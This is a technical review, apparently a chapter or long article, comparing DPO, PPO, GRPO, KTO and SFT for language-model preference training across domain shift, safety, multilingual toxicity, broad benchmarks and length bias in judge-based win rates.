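In the standard setting, which Karouzos and colleagues call "source-only", a model had SFT and then preference training, both in the first domain. For summaries, the preference data were about 92,000 human-labelled pairs from Reddit. All training used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. DPO's learning rate for Llama was ten times that of PPO and GRPO, and over twelve times KTO's, so differences in score may reflect the learning rates as well as the training objectives. The paper reports one score for each setting and does not indicate how much scores would vary between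 runs.

GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, judged the summaries and forum answers by comparing each with one written by a person. Three volunteers per forum each compared up to 60 pairs of answers to check the model's judgments. The model agreed with individual volunteers on 62–80% of pairs, and the volunteers agreed with each other on 69% of pairs for engineering and 77% for cooking.

The judge was therefore about as reliable as a volunteer, but the volunteers weren't very reliable. Cohen's kappa between volunteers averaged only 0.25 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so differences of a few points on the forum questions are weak evidence. The volunteers didn't rate any summaries.

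### From Reddit posts to news articles

These are Llama's win rates when all its training data came from Reddit:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| DPO without SFT | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 |

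DPO after SFT scored almost the same as PPO and GRPO on news but much higher on Reddit, which made its gap between the two domains much larger. Compared with SFT alone, it gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement carried over to the new domain.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO are "highly brittle under domain shift". This describes the gap fairly but could mislead someone choosing a model. On these results, a developer who needed only news summaries could use any of the three methods, and one who needed both kinds of summary would clearly prefer DPO. The conclusion fits KTO and ORPO better than DPO. Depending on whether SFT came first, KTO scored 41% or 51% on news and ORPO 35% or 48%, all lower than PPO and GRPO.

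DPO's advantage over SFT depends on which of the two DPO rows in the paper's main table began with SFT, and the table is easy to misread on this point. The discussion of the results gives the source-only DPO model a gap of 31.8 points, which matches the row with the higher news score, so that row is SFT followed by DPO. DPO without SFT scored 38.3% on news, only 2 points more than SFT alone, so only the combination did well.

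PPO's win rate fell to 44% on Reddit, slightly lower than before any training, but rose to 60% on news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting, meaning that PPO erased some of what SFT had taught the model about Reddit summaries. Forgetting could explain the fall on Reddit but not the rise on news, because the base model won only 16% of comparisons there.

### Adding news to the SFT stage

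The Llama results did not carry over to OLMo. When trained only on Reddit data, the OLMo models scored between 39% and 43% on news with SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO, compared with 39% for the base model. DPO also scored only 41% on Reddit itself. Its low scores look more like the result of an unsuccessful training run than a limit of the method, because DPO on the same Reddit preferences worked very well when the SFT stage had included news.

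In that setting, SFT used human-written summaries from both domains, while all the preferences still came from Reddit:

| Training after mixed SFT | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 57.3% | 41.5% | 40.4% |
| DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 87.8% | 66.9% |
| KTO | 60.9% | 55.4% | 77.4% | 62.1% |
| ORPO | 60.8% | 57.0% | 65.1% | 56.6% |
| PPO | 62.5% | 58.1% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
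| GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |

DPO scored highest on news with both models, beating the next method by 8 points with Llama and by 5 with OLMo. It also had the largest gap with both. The comparison tests whether preferences learned on Reddit improve summaries of other material, but news isn't a wholly new domain because the models had already seen news articles during SFT.

When Llama had SFT on news and went straight to DPO on Reddit preferences, it scored 56.8% on news and 67.8% on Reddit. An extra round of SFT on Reddit before DPO raised the news score to 65.6% and the Reddit score to 91.9%. Karouzos and colleagues think the extra round prepared the model for the kind of summary used in DPO. However, OLMo reached 91.0% on Reddit without the extra round.

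All three tests measured transfer only from Reddit preferences to news. The SFT results suggest that transfer in the other direction would look very different. Llama fine-tuned only on news summaries won 66.2% of comparisons on Reddit and 54.9% on news, and it beat the model fine-tuned on Reddit at summarising Reddit posts. Some of the gap between Reddit and news must therefore come from how easy the human summaries are to beat, rather than from a failure to generalise.

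The models were also small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the Pythia experiments, larger models deteriorated less under DPO-style training. A much larger model might therefore lose less performance when moved to news, but these experiments can't show whether the extra size would help DPO more than PPO.

### Synthetic data from the new domain

Collecting human preferences for every new domain is expensive, so Karouzos and colleagues also tried synthetic ones. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, to generate three answers to each prompt from the new domain, and labelled each as preferred over the original human answer. GPT-5-nano's judgements matched these labels in 96.5% of the news pairs they checked. They then used the synthetic data in both the SFT and preference stages.

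| Training on synthetic news data | Llama, news | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 83.4% | 70.5% |
| DPO | 78.5% | 72.3% |
| KTO | 83.0% | 70.2% |
| ORPO | 82.4% | 71.5% |
| GRPO | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| PPO | 61.4% | 60.9% |

With Llama, training on the synthetic data instead of Reddit raised SFT from 36% to 83%, a far larger change than switching between preference methods made. All the methods except PPO scored within 5 points of each other. With data this good, learning from the rejected answers added little or nothing, and Llama did slightly better with SFT alone than with DPO. The amount of data hardly mattered either, as a tenth of the synthetic examples gave 83.7% with SFT and 77.1% with DPO.

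These scores are weak evidence about generalisation, because news had become the training domain. They mostly show that a small model can learn to write like a large one whose style the judge prefers. The Llama SFT model won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit, more than it won on news, although it had trained on no Reddit data.

PPO's figures need particular caution because one version of the paper gives the Reddit win rate of Llama with PPO and synthetic data as 31.87% in the text but 71.87% in the table.

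The models trained on synthetic data also wrote very similar summaries. Karouzos and colleagues used the same measures of diversity as Kirk and colleagues, with 16 summaries of each news article. For variety in meaning, where higher is more varied, the Llama scores were:

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
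| SFT on both domains | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On synthetic data, SFT lost as much variety as DPO did, so the cause must be the data rather than preference training. Summaries of different articles were also alike. Those of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and followed the same template. The DPO model trained on Reddit wrote each summary in a different voice.

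Karouzos and colleagues write that reinforcement learning preserves diversity better than offline methods. Both PPO and GRPO did so on synthetic data. With Reddit data only, however, GRPO's summaries varied less in meaning than KTO's, and PPO's varied the least in both wording and meaning.

### Engineering advice for cooks

The methods differed little when Llama models trained on an engineering forum were tested on cooking questions. The models scored 60.1% with SFT, 61.5% with DPO, 58.1% with PPO and 62.0% with GRPO, compared with 61.4% for the base model. Because no method clearly beat the base model, these results are weak evidence about which one generalises best.

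With OLMo, SFT scored 64.4%, against 57.5% for DPO and about 58% for both PPO and GRPO. This is the study's clearest case of SFT alone beating SFT followed by DPO in a new domain. However, the 7-point difference is weak evidence because the volunteers' agreement on this kind of question was low.

Similar win rates could also hide real differences between answers. One user asked why recipes call for chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The answer from Llama trained with DPO on engineering data was mainly about fat running off the pan, smoke and the danger of an oven fire. The answer from the version whose SFT stage had included cooking questions was about stock and gravy. The judge often rated such answers as similarly helpful.

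Karouzos and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to have the judge also consider whether the answer suited the forum. They told the judge to expect "a professional culinary persona" and common kitchen terms, and to mark down engineering or scientific jargon. The judge then found mismatches it had missed with the ordinary helpfulness prompt. Win rates based on helpfulness alone can miss such mismatches, although the researchers nearly guaranteed this result by naming the fault to look for, and a cook worried about a smoky oven might still prefer the engineer's answer.

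### New kinds of harmful request

The safety score was the share of a model's responses that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag. The base models scored between 33% and 48%, depending on the model and type of prompt.

Among the methods that used no synthetic data, Karouzos and colleagues recommend KTO as the best balance of safety and robustness, but its results were erratic. Two Llama models were trained with KTO on cybercrime data, one after SFT and the other without it. They scored 70.5% and 35.5% on violence. PPO had almost no effect on OLMo. After SFT on both kinds of prompt, the PPO model scored 36.6% on cybercrime and 49.5% on violence, each about 1 point above the base model.

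Synthetic data again helped far more than changing the method, except in the case of DPO. The synthetic examples were safe answers to prompts about violence and physical harm:

| Training on synthetic safety data, OLMo | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 74.5% | 63.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 99.8% | 96.0% |

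DPO made a nearly perfect model considerably less safe, even on the type of prompt in its training data. Training with KTO on the same data didn't do this damage, so the data alone can't explain it. Razin and colleagues similarly found that training a model with DPO to prefer refusals made it refuse less often. Likelihood displacement could be the cause here too, but testing that would require tracking the probabilities of the preferred answers during training.

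DPO did much better in a study by Janiak and colleagues. They started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions, then trained it with DPO, PPO, KTO or ORPO on a mixture of general and safety preferences. The safety preferences came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the public dataset that also supplied the other study's prompts. They tested the models on new harmful requests from two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses, and its safety judgements matched human ones 98% of the time in a separate check.

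These are the shares of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, at a temperature of 0.1:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (new) | DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

On familiar requests, the four preference methods (DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO) scored within 6 points of each other. On DataAdvisor, DPO and PPO almost never gave a harmful answer, while KTO and ORPO often did. All four rarely refused harmless prompts, so DPO and PPO hadn't just learned to refuse everything.

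The comparison with SFT is unfair because the SFT model was not trained on any safety data. ORPO is a better comparison because it was trained on the safety preferences with a loss that includes SFT on the preferred answers. The ORPO model still answered half of the DataAdvisor requests. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT part of the loss made ORPO less effective. Training a model using only SFT on the same preferred safety answers would have tested this directly.

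Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but did little better than SFT. The SFT model's answers are nearly identical at a low temperature, so picking the best of 16 made little difference. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation test, where the SFT model could already write decent summaries, best-of-16 outperformed PPO.

DPO did better than KTO with LLaMA-7B but worse with Qwen2. Janiak and colleagues first posted the study in September 2025 with results for LLaMA-7B only, and the version published in March 2026 added Qwen2, without PPO. The Qwen2 model trained with DPO responded harmfully to 42% of the requests in each new collection, compared with 17% and 16% for the model trained with KTO. Neither study supports a general ranking of DPO and KTO on safety.

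### Accuracy, length and helpful refusals

Janiak and colleagues measured four other qualities. **Factuality** meant that a response was correct and complete, **conciseness** meant that it was suitably brief, and **proactivity** meant that a refusal also explained the danger or offered a safer alternative. **Diversity** was how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed. For the first three, the score is usually the share of responses that the judge rated at least as good as a reference answer. This is more generous than a win rate because ties count as successes.

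On the familiar AlpacaFarm instructions, factuality scores ranged from 76% to 80%. On Sequential Instructions, a set of multi-step prompts created by Kirk and colleagues, the scores were 84% for KTO, 83% for DPO, 77% for ORPO, 76% for SFT and 75% for PPO. On AlpacaEval, the range was narrower, from 59% for PPO to 66% for KTO, with DPO at 63% and SFT at 62%. This is modest evidence that DPO and KTO transfer better than SFT on factuality.

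Inconsistent figures in the paper weaken the case against PPO. A separate table of error rates implies factuality scores for PPO of 66% on AlpacaEval and 84% on Sequential Instructions, which would put it level with KTO. The two sets of figures also differ on conciseness on AlpacaEval, where PPO is the most concise method in one set, at 58%, and the least concise in the other, at 17%. The paper's conclusion that PPO best balances conciseness with proactivity depends on the set with the 58% score.

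DPO was the most proactive, scoring 56% on BeaverTails, compared with 43% for PPO, 30% for KTO and 10% for SFT. Its answers were also long, which gives a model more room to add advice to a refusal. On ordinary instructions, this length hurt its conciseness, which fell from 49% on AlpacaFarm to 32% on AlpacaEval. However, the judge matched human opinion on conciseness only 63% of the time. Differences in overall diversity were small.

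Summarising Reddit posts was another test on unfamiliar prompts, since summarising made up less than 1% of the instruction data. The five trained models scored almost the same on conciseness, between 53.7% and 54.4%, although Janiak and colleagues say that DPO and KTO did exceptionally well. Those two stood out only in their generalisation gaps, which were negative because both had scored so badly on familiar instructions.

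### From English to other languages

A new language is a large change of input, but the preferences can stay the same. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models with DPO on about 24,600 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of each. This is how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

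| Model | Before DPO | After DPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The smaller improvement in the larger models is probably due more to how they were trained than to their size. The researchers updated every parameter of the two smallest models but less than 2% of the parameters in the others.

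They also looked inside mGPT to find out why English training had worked in other languages. A language model contains units called neurons, each of which makes certain tokens more likely when active. The researchers identified 36 out of 196,608 that responded to the toxic prompts and promoted toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. DPO in English made them less active in all 17 languages. Turning the same neurons down by hand, without any training, cut the average toxicity score from 0.175 to 0.032, which is good evidence that they were part of the cause of the toxic output.

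If the languages share these neurons, DPO should transfer best to languages that the model represents similarly to English. This similarity was measured by how well the model's internal states could match a sentence to its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matching (correlation 0.73). Spanish, German and other close relatives of English improved most, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. Those four also had the least text in mGPT's original training data.

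The training made the text less fluent by an automatic measure in all six models, and more repetitive in the larger ones. Only BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters was tested for general knowledge and reasoning, in four languages, and its scores hardly changed.

Li and colleagues didn't train any models with SFT or PPO, so their results show that DPO can generalise across languages, but not whether it does so better than those methods. They also point to earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages. Avoiding toxic words may transfer unusually easily.

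*CroCo* (2026) compares DPO with SFT in a multilingual setting. The DPO pairs consisted of the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model trained only on English preferences but built on a multilingual language model. DPO improved results in most languages and outperformed SFT, which caused severe forgetting in both models tested. *CroCo* suggests this is because DPO needs only the ranking within each language to be right. If the reward model scores every Korean answer 2 points too low, the difference between two Korean answers' scores doesn't change. The result favours DPO over standard SFT, but training on the model's own answers may have helped prevent forgetting, regardless of the loss function.

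Like DPO, GRPO can produce gains that transfer between languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models with GRPO in one of eleven languages at a time and tested them in all eleven. Much of the improvement carried over, and English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali gave the best transfer to Chinese. Transfer was weaker for languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helped more.

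## DPO, PPO and SFT on broad benchmarks

Most developers want a model that does more than summarise posts or refuse harmful requests, so many comparisons use a wide range of tests, covering school mathematics, programming, exam questions, safety and open-ended chat. Most of these tests differ considerably from the preference data, so they are a rough check on generalisation. They also leave more room for disagreement about which method is better, because a method can improve at chat and get worse at code.

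In a 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues proved that PPO cannot reach some solutions to the DPO loss. They also tested both methods on dialogue, safety and programming, and reported that PPO could surpass the alternatives "in all cases", though their tables contain some exceptions.

### Dialogue, safety and code

The dialogue experiment used Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer on 42% of prompts and the DPO model's on 30%, and called the other 28% ties. Both models easily beat the SFT model, with DPO winning 53% of comparisons and losing 16%, and PPO winning 58% and losing 13%. The evidence that preference training helped is therefore stronger than the evidence about which kind was better. PPO's lead over iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on the model's own answers, was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

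For safety, they used preference data with separate labels for how helpful and how safe each answer is. Helpfulness in the table is a reward model's score relative to a model that the dataset's creators had released:

| Training, Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety and scored slightly higher with the older Llama 1 (100% against 98.6%). PPO's advantage was that its safe answers were also helpful.

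The DPO result depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. Starting from a model with SFT on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. SFT on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, with a helpfulness score of +2.46. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe raised it to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86, presumably because the model had learned from those pairs which of two safe answers was more useful. The main comparison used this last version, which was the safest but one of the least helpful. PPO reached 99.5% without any of this preparation, and the extra SFT raised its helpfulness to +4.47, so it would have beaten any of these DPO models.

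The programming tests used Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for code. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the score is the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solves. These are the results for the introductory problems:

| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

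SFT narrowly beat PPO on both introductory and harder problems at the smallest model size. PPO beat SFT only in larger models. Iterative DPO never improved on SFT.

CodeContests has harder problems. The 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers submitted ten of them to hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. DPO can therefore fail completely on code, but this failure is weak evidence of how a working DPO model would compare with PPO.

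PPO also had no reward model in the programming tests. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test case and 0 otherwise, which makes this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than RLHF. On APPS, iterative DPO used the same test cases to label programs, but with only five samples per problem. When all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. The results are good evidence that PPO makes better use of a reliable checker than DPO does, but little evidence of how PPO performs with a learned reward model, which is what most people mean by RLHF.

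### How tuning changed the result

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of three improvements to PPO, adding them one at a time. In this table, the CodeContests score is the share of problems that at least one of 1,000 programs solved:

| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
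| And larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| And a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the value network's estimate. Normalising puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale, so a few extreme rewards can't dominate an update. Larger batches average out more of the noise in the sampled answers. The third change moves the reference model slowly towards the trained model instead of keeping it frozen, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the trained model as close to its starting point.

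Basic PPO halved the introductory APPS score to 18.0%, while iterative DPO scored 34.2%. With only these results, the researchers could have published the opposite conclusion about code. On dialogue, however, tuning PPO hardly mattered, since basic PPO already scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO.

This may explain some of the disagreement between teams that compared PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries. PPO has more parts to get wrong, so results from a default configuration may reflect that configuration rather than PPO itself. This also supports DPO's reputation for being easier to use, though the changes in the safety results show that DPO needs careful preparation too.

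### The same comparison on many datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test with learned reward models. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an open Llama 2-based model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their 11 benchmarks covered six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score was the average of the six categories, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

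They first trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. They got the best results from UltraFeedback, using its separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Truthfulness rose by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6. Factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the SFT model's with every dataset, and coding scores fell with half of them.

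After DPO on three of the datasets, the model was worse overall than it had been after SFT. Two of the three were collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, and training on them lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1 respectively. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the drop in safety came from the preferences in the data rather than from a failure of DPO to learn them.

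They then trained models with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled pairs for the reward model as for DPO:

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. That is much smaller than the 9.5-point gap between the best and worst datasets for DPO, so a developer with a mediocre dataset would gain far more by replacing the data than by switching from DPO to PPO. Both methods scored below SFT on the Arena data, and DPO also scored 0.1 points below SFT on Stack Exchange.

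PPO and DPO also differed by skill in ways the average doesn't show. PPO was better at coding on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and DPO was more truthful on four of the five. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes almost entirely from the Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On three of the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. PPO seems to have learned less of a bad preference from the Arena data, which is useful but not the same as being safer in general.

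PPO can also train on unlabelled prompts. Using prompts from GSM8K's training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, prompts from outside that dataset made the results worse. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this reward model generalised poorly to unfamiliar prompts. On UltraFeedback prompts, the larger reward model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

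They repeated parts of the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Average | Reasoning | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.3 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 92.8 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 91.7 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 64.9 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 91.4 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 65.8 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 91.8 |
| The same, with extra mathematics and code prompts | 58.9 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 91.0 |

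DPO raised the average by 2.8 points because gains in truthfulness and instruction following outweighed losses in reasoning, coding and safety. The last PPO run scored below SFT, with reasoning down by 18 points. Its only listed difference from the best run was the set of prompts, which were meant to help with mathematics and code. A developer who values predictable results might reasonably accept DPO's slightly lower average.

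### How longer answers inflate win rates

Some of the apparent improvement in instruction following may come from longer answers, which the language-model judge in AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in that category, tends to prefer. Ivison and colleagues noticed that AlpacaEval scores could keep improving during long PPO runs while scores on GSM8K and on another instruction-following test, IFEval, fell.

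Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much verbosity can affect a model's score. They asked a version of GPT-4 to answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, then compared its answers with its own standard ones. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The change in style moved the same model's score by 41 points.

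Preference training can cause the same change in style. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, where preferred answers are only about 5% longer than rejected ones (80 tokens on average, against 76). Within the first tenth of an epoch, the DPO model was writing answers almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate peaked at that point, while the length and the KL divergence continued to grow.

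The implicit reward helps explain this. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variation on answers that the DPO models wrote. The length bias was therefore a failure to generalise, and tests on held-out pairs from the dataset would not have revealed it.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of DPO's advantage over SFT depends on answer length. It compared the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 2, using GPT-4 as both the judge and the opponent. GPT-4's answers averaged 363 words in the ordinary test. In the adjusted test, each GPT-4 answer fell in the same 200-word range as the Tülu 2 answer it was compared with.

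| Tülu 2 13B | Average length | Ordinary win rate | Win rate at similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 193 words | 4.35% | 8.07% |
| SFT, then DPO | 277 words | 10.82% | 13.17% |
| Gain from DPO | 84 words | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |

Matching the lengths removed about a fifth of DPO's gain. It removed about a third for the 7-billion-parameter version and about a sixth for the 70-billion-parameter version. So differences in length explain only part of DPO's advantage over SFT.

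AlpacaEval now offers a statistical correction instead. Dubois and colleagues fit a model of the judge's decisions that, in simplified form, is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ set how much length and difficulty matter. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so adding 1,000 words to an answer that is already long has little effect. To estimate the win rate at equal lengths, they set $\Delta$ to zero. For example, if the quality and difficulty terms are both 0 and the length term is 0.6, the model wins 65% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

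With this correction, GPT-4's scores for concise and detailed answers were 41.9% and 51.6%, a difference of about 10 points instead of 41. The correlation between the ranking of models and votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking. However, the correction doesn't completely remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the corrected win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the answer length the prompt requested.

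Hu and colleagues object that the correction moves the score further from human opinion. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its standard ones only 10.8% of the time, compared with an uncorrected score of 16.0% and a corrected one of 35.2%. This gap is partly intended, because the correction estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long. The human judges compared answers of different lengths, and people often want detail. The corrected rate is therefore better for judging whether training improved anything besides length, though the uncorrected rate better predicts which answer users will choose.

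Developers can also reduce answer length during training. Park and colleagues added the term $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to DPO's reward margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The term lowers the loss when the preferred answer is longer, so those pairs influence the model less, while pairs with a shorter preferred answer influence it more. On HH-RLHF, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and finished higher than with ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long. However, a similar penalty didn't stop over-optimisation in the later Pythia experiments on Reddit summaries.

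### DPO with and without SFT first

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) used Mistral-7B to test what the preliminary SFT stage contributes to benchmark scores, which neither Xu nor Ivison had tested. They applied DPO to the Zephyr project's SFT model, which had been trained on general dialogues, using about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also applied DPO directly to the original Mistral model. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions.

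| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, then DPO | DPO without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.8% | 30.6% | 36.0% |
| MMLU | 60.9% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 43.7% | 44.8% | 51.2% |
| HellaSwag | 81.7% | 82.1% | 85.0% |

Adding DPO to SFT raised the mathematics score by 4 points and otherwise changed little. DPO without SFT scored best on all four tests, but it scored lower than SFT alone on MT-Bench, which measures conversational ability.

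These results could mean that DPO taught the model more without SFT, but it is at least as likely that SFT on dialogues damaged abilities Mistral already had and that DPO left them intact. Mistral's scores before SFT or DPO would help to separate the two explanations, but the tables do not include them. Either way, exam scores were better without SFT and conversation was better with it, so a benchmark average could hide the reason for doing SFT.

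Karouzos and colleagues also found that DPO without SFT did poorly at summarising news, a writing task in a new domain. SFT may matter most when the model has to produce answers in a particular form. Many of Saeidi's other tests only require the model to choose between given answers.

An instruction-tuned version of Mistral scored 68.2% on TruthfulQA after DPO and 49.5% after further SFT. On GSM8K, SFT did better, scoring 37.7% to DPO's 33.6%. DPO was trained on UltraFeedback and SFT on a set of dialogues, so either difference may come from the data rather than the loss.

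Saeidi and colleagues also found that all the preference methods did best on MT-Bench when trained on only 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. This fits the idea that DPO overfits quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with the original Zephyr work, where a very similar starting model's MT-Bench score kept rising through three epochs on almost the same data.

### SFT and DPO at four model sizes

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran every method in one framework, oxRL, to try to remove differences in software and settings. The study consists of about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

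One of the methods was SimPO, a DPO-style method with no reference model. It uses each answer's average log-probability per token, so that long answers have no built-in advantage or disadvantage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a target for the margin. The GSM8K scores were:

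| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

SFT beat DPO by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters but lost by 7 points at 7 billion, while SimPO went from worst to best. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict rankings at larger sizes. The largest models were the only ones in this table trained with LoRA, but LoRA made little difference to SFT or DPO when Li tried it at 3 billion parameters, so model size is the more likely cause of the change in rankings.

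But the reversal could be partly due to the data, which also differed between SFT and DPO. SFT trained the model on the correct solutions supplied with GSM8K, while DPO compared answers the model itself had written. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 31%, so it had a lot to learn from the supplied solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 76% and may have gained more from comparing its own good and bad attempts.

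Answer format had a large effect too. The main score was strict, counting an answer only if it was in the expected format, which is why the 3-billion-parameter model seems worse than the smallest one. With a more flexible method of finding the answer, the larger model scored 62.9% before training. SFT lowered this flexible score to 44.3% and DPO lowered it to 42.9%, although both raised the strict score. Training may therefore have improved only how the model presented its answers, not its mathematics.

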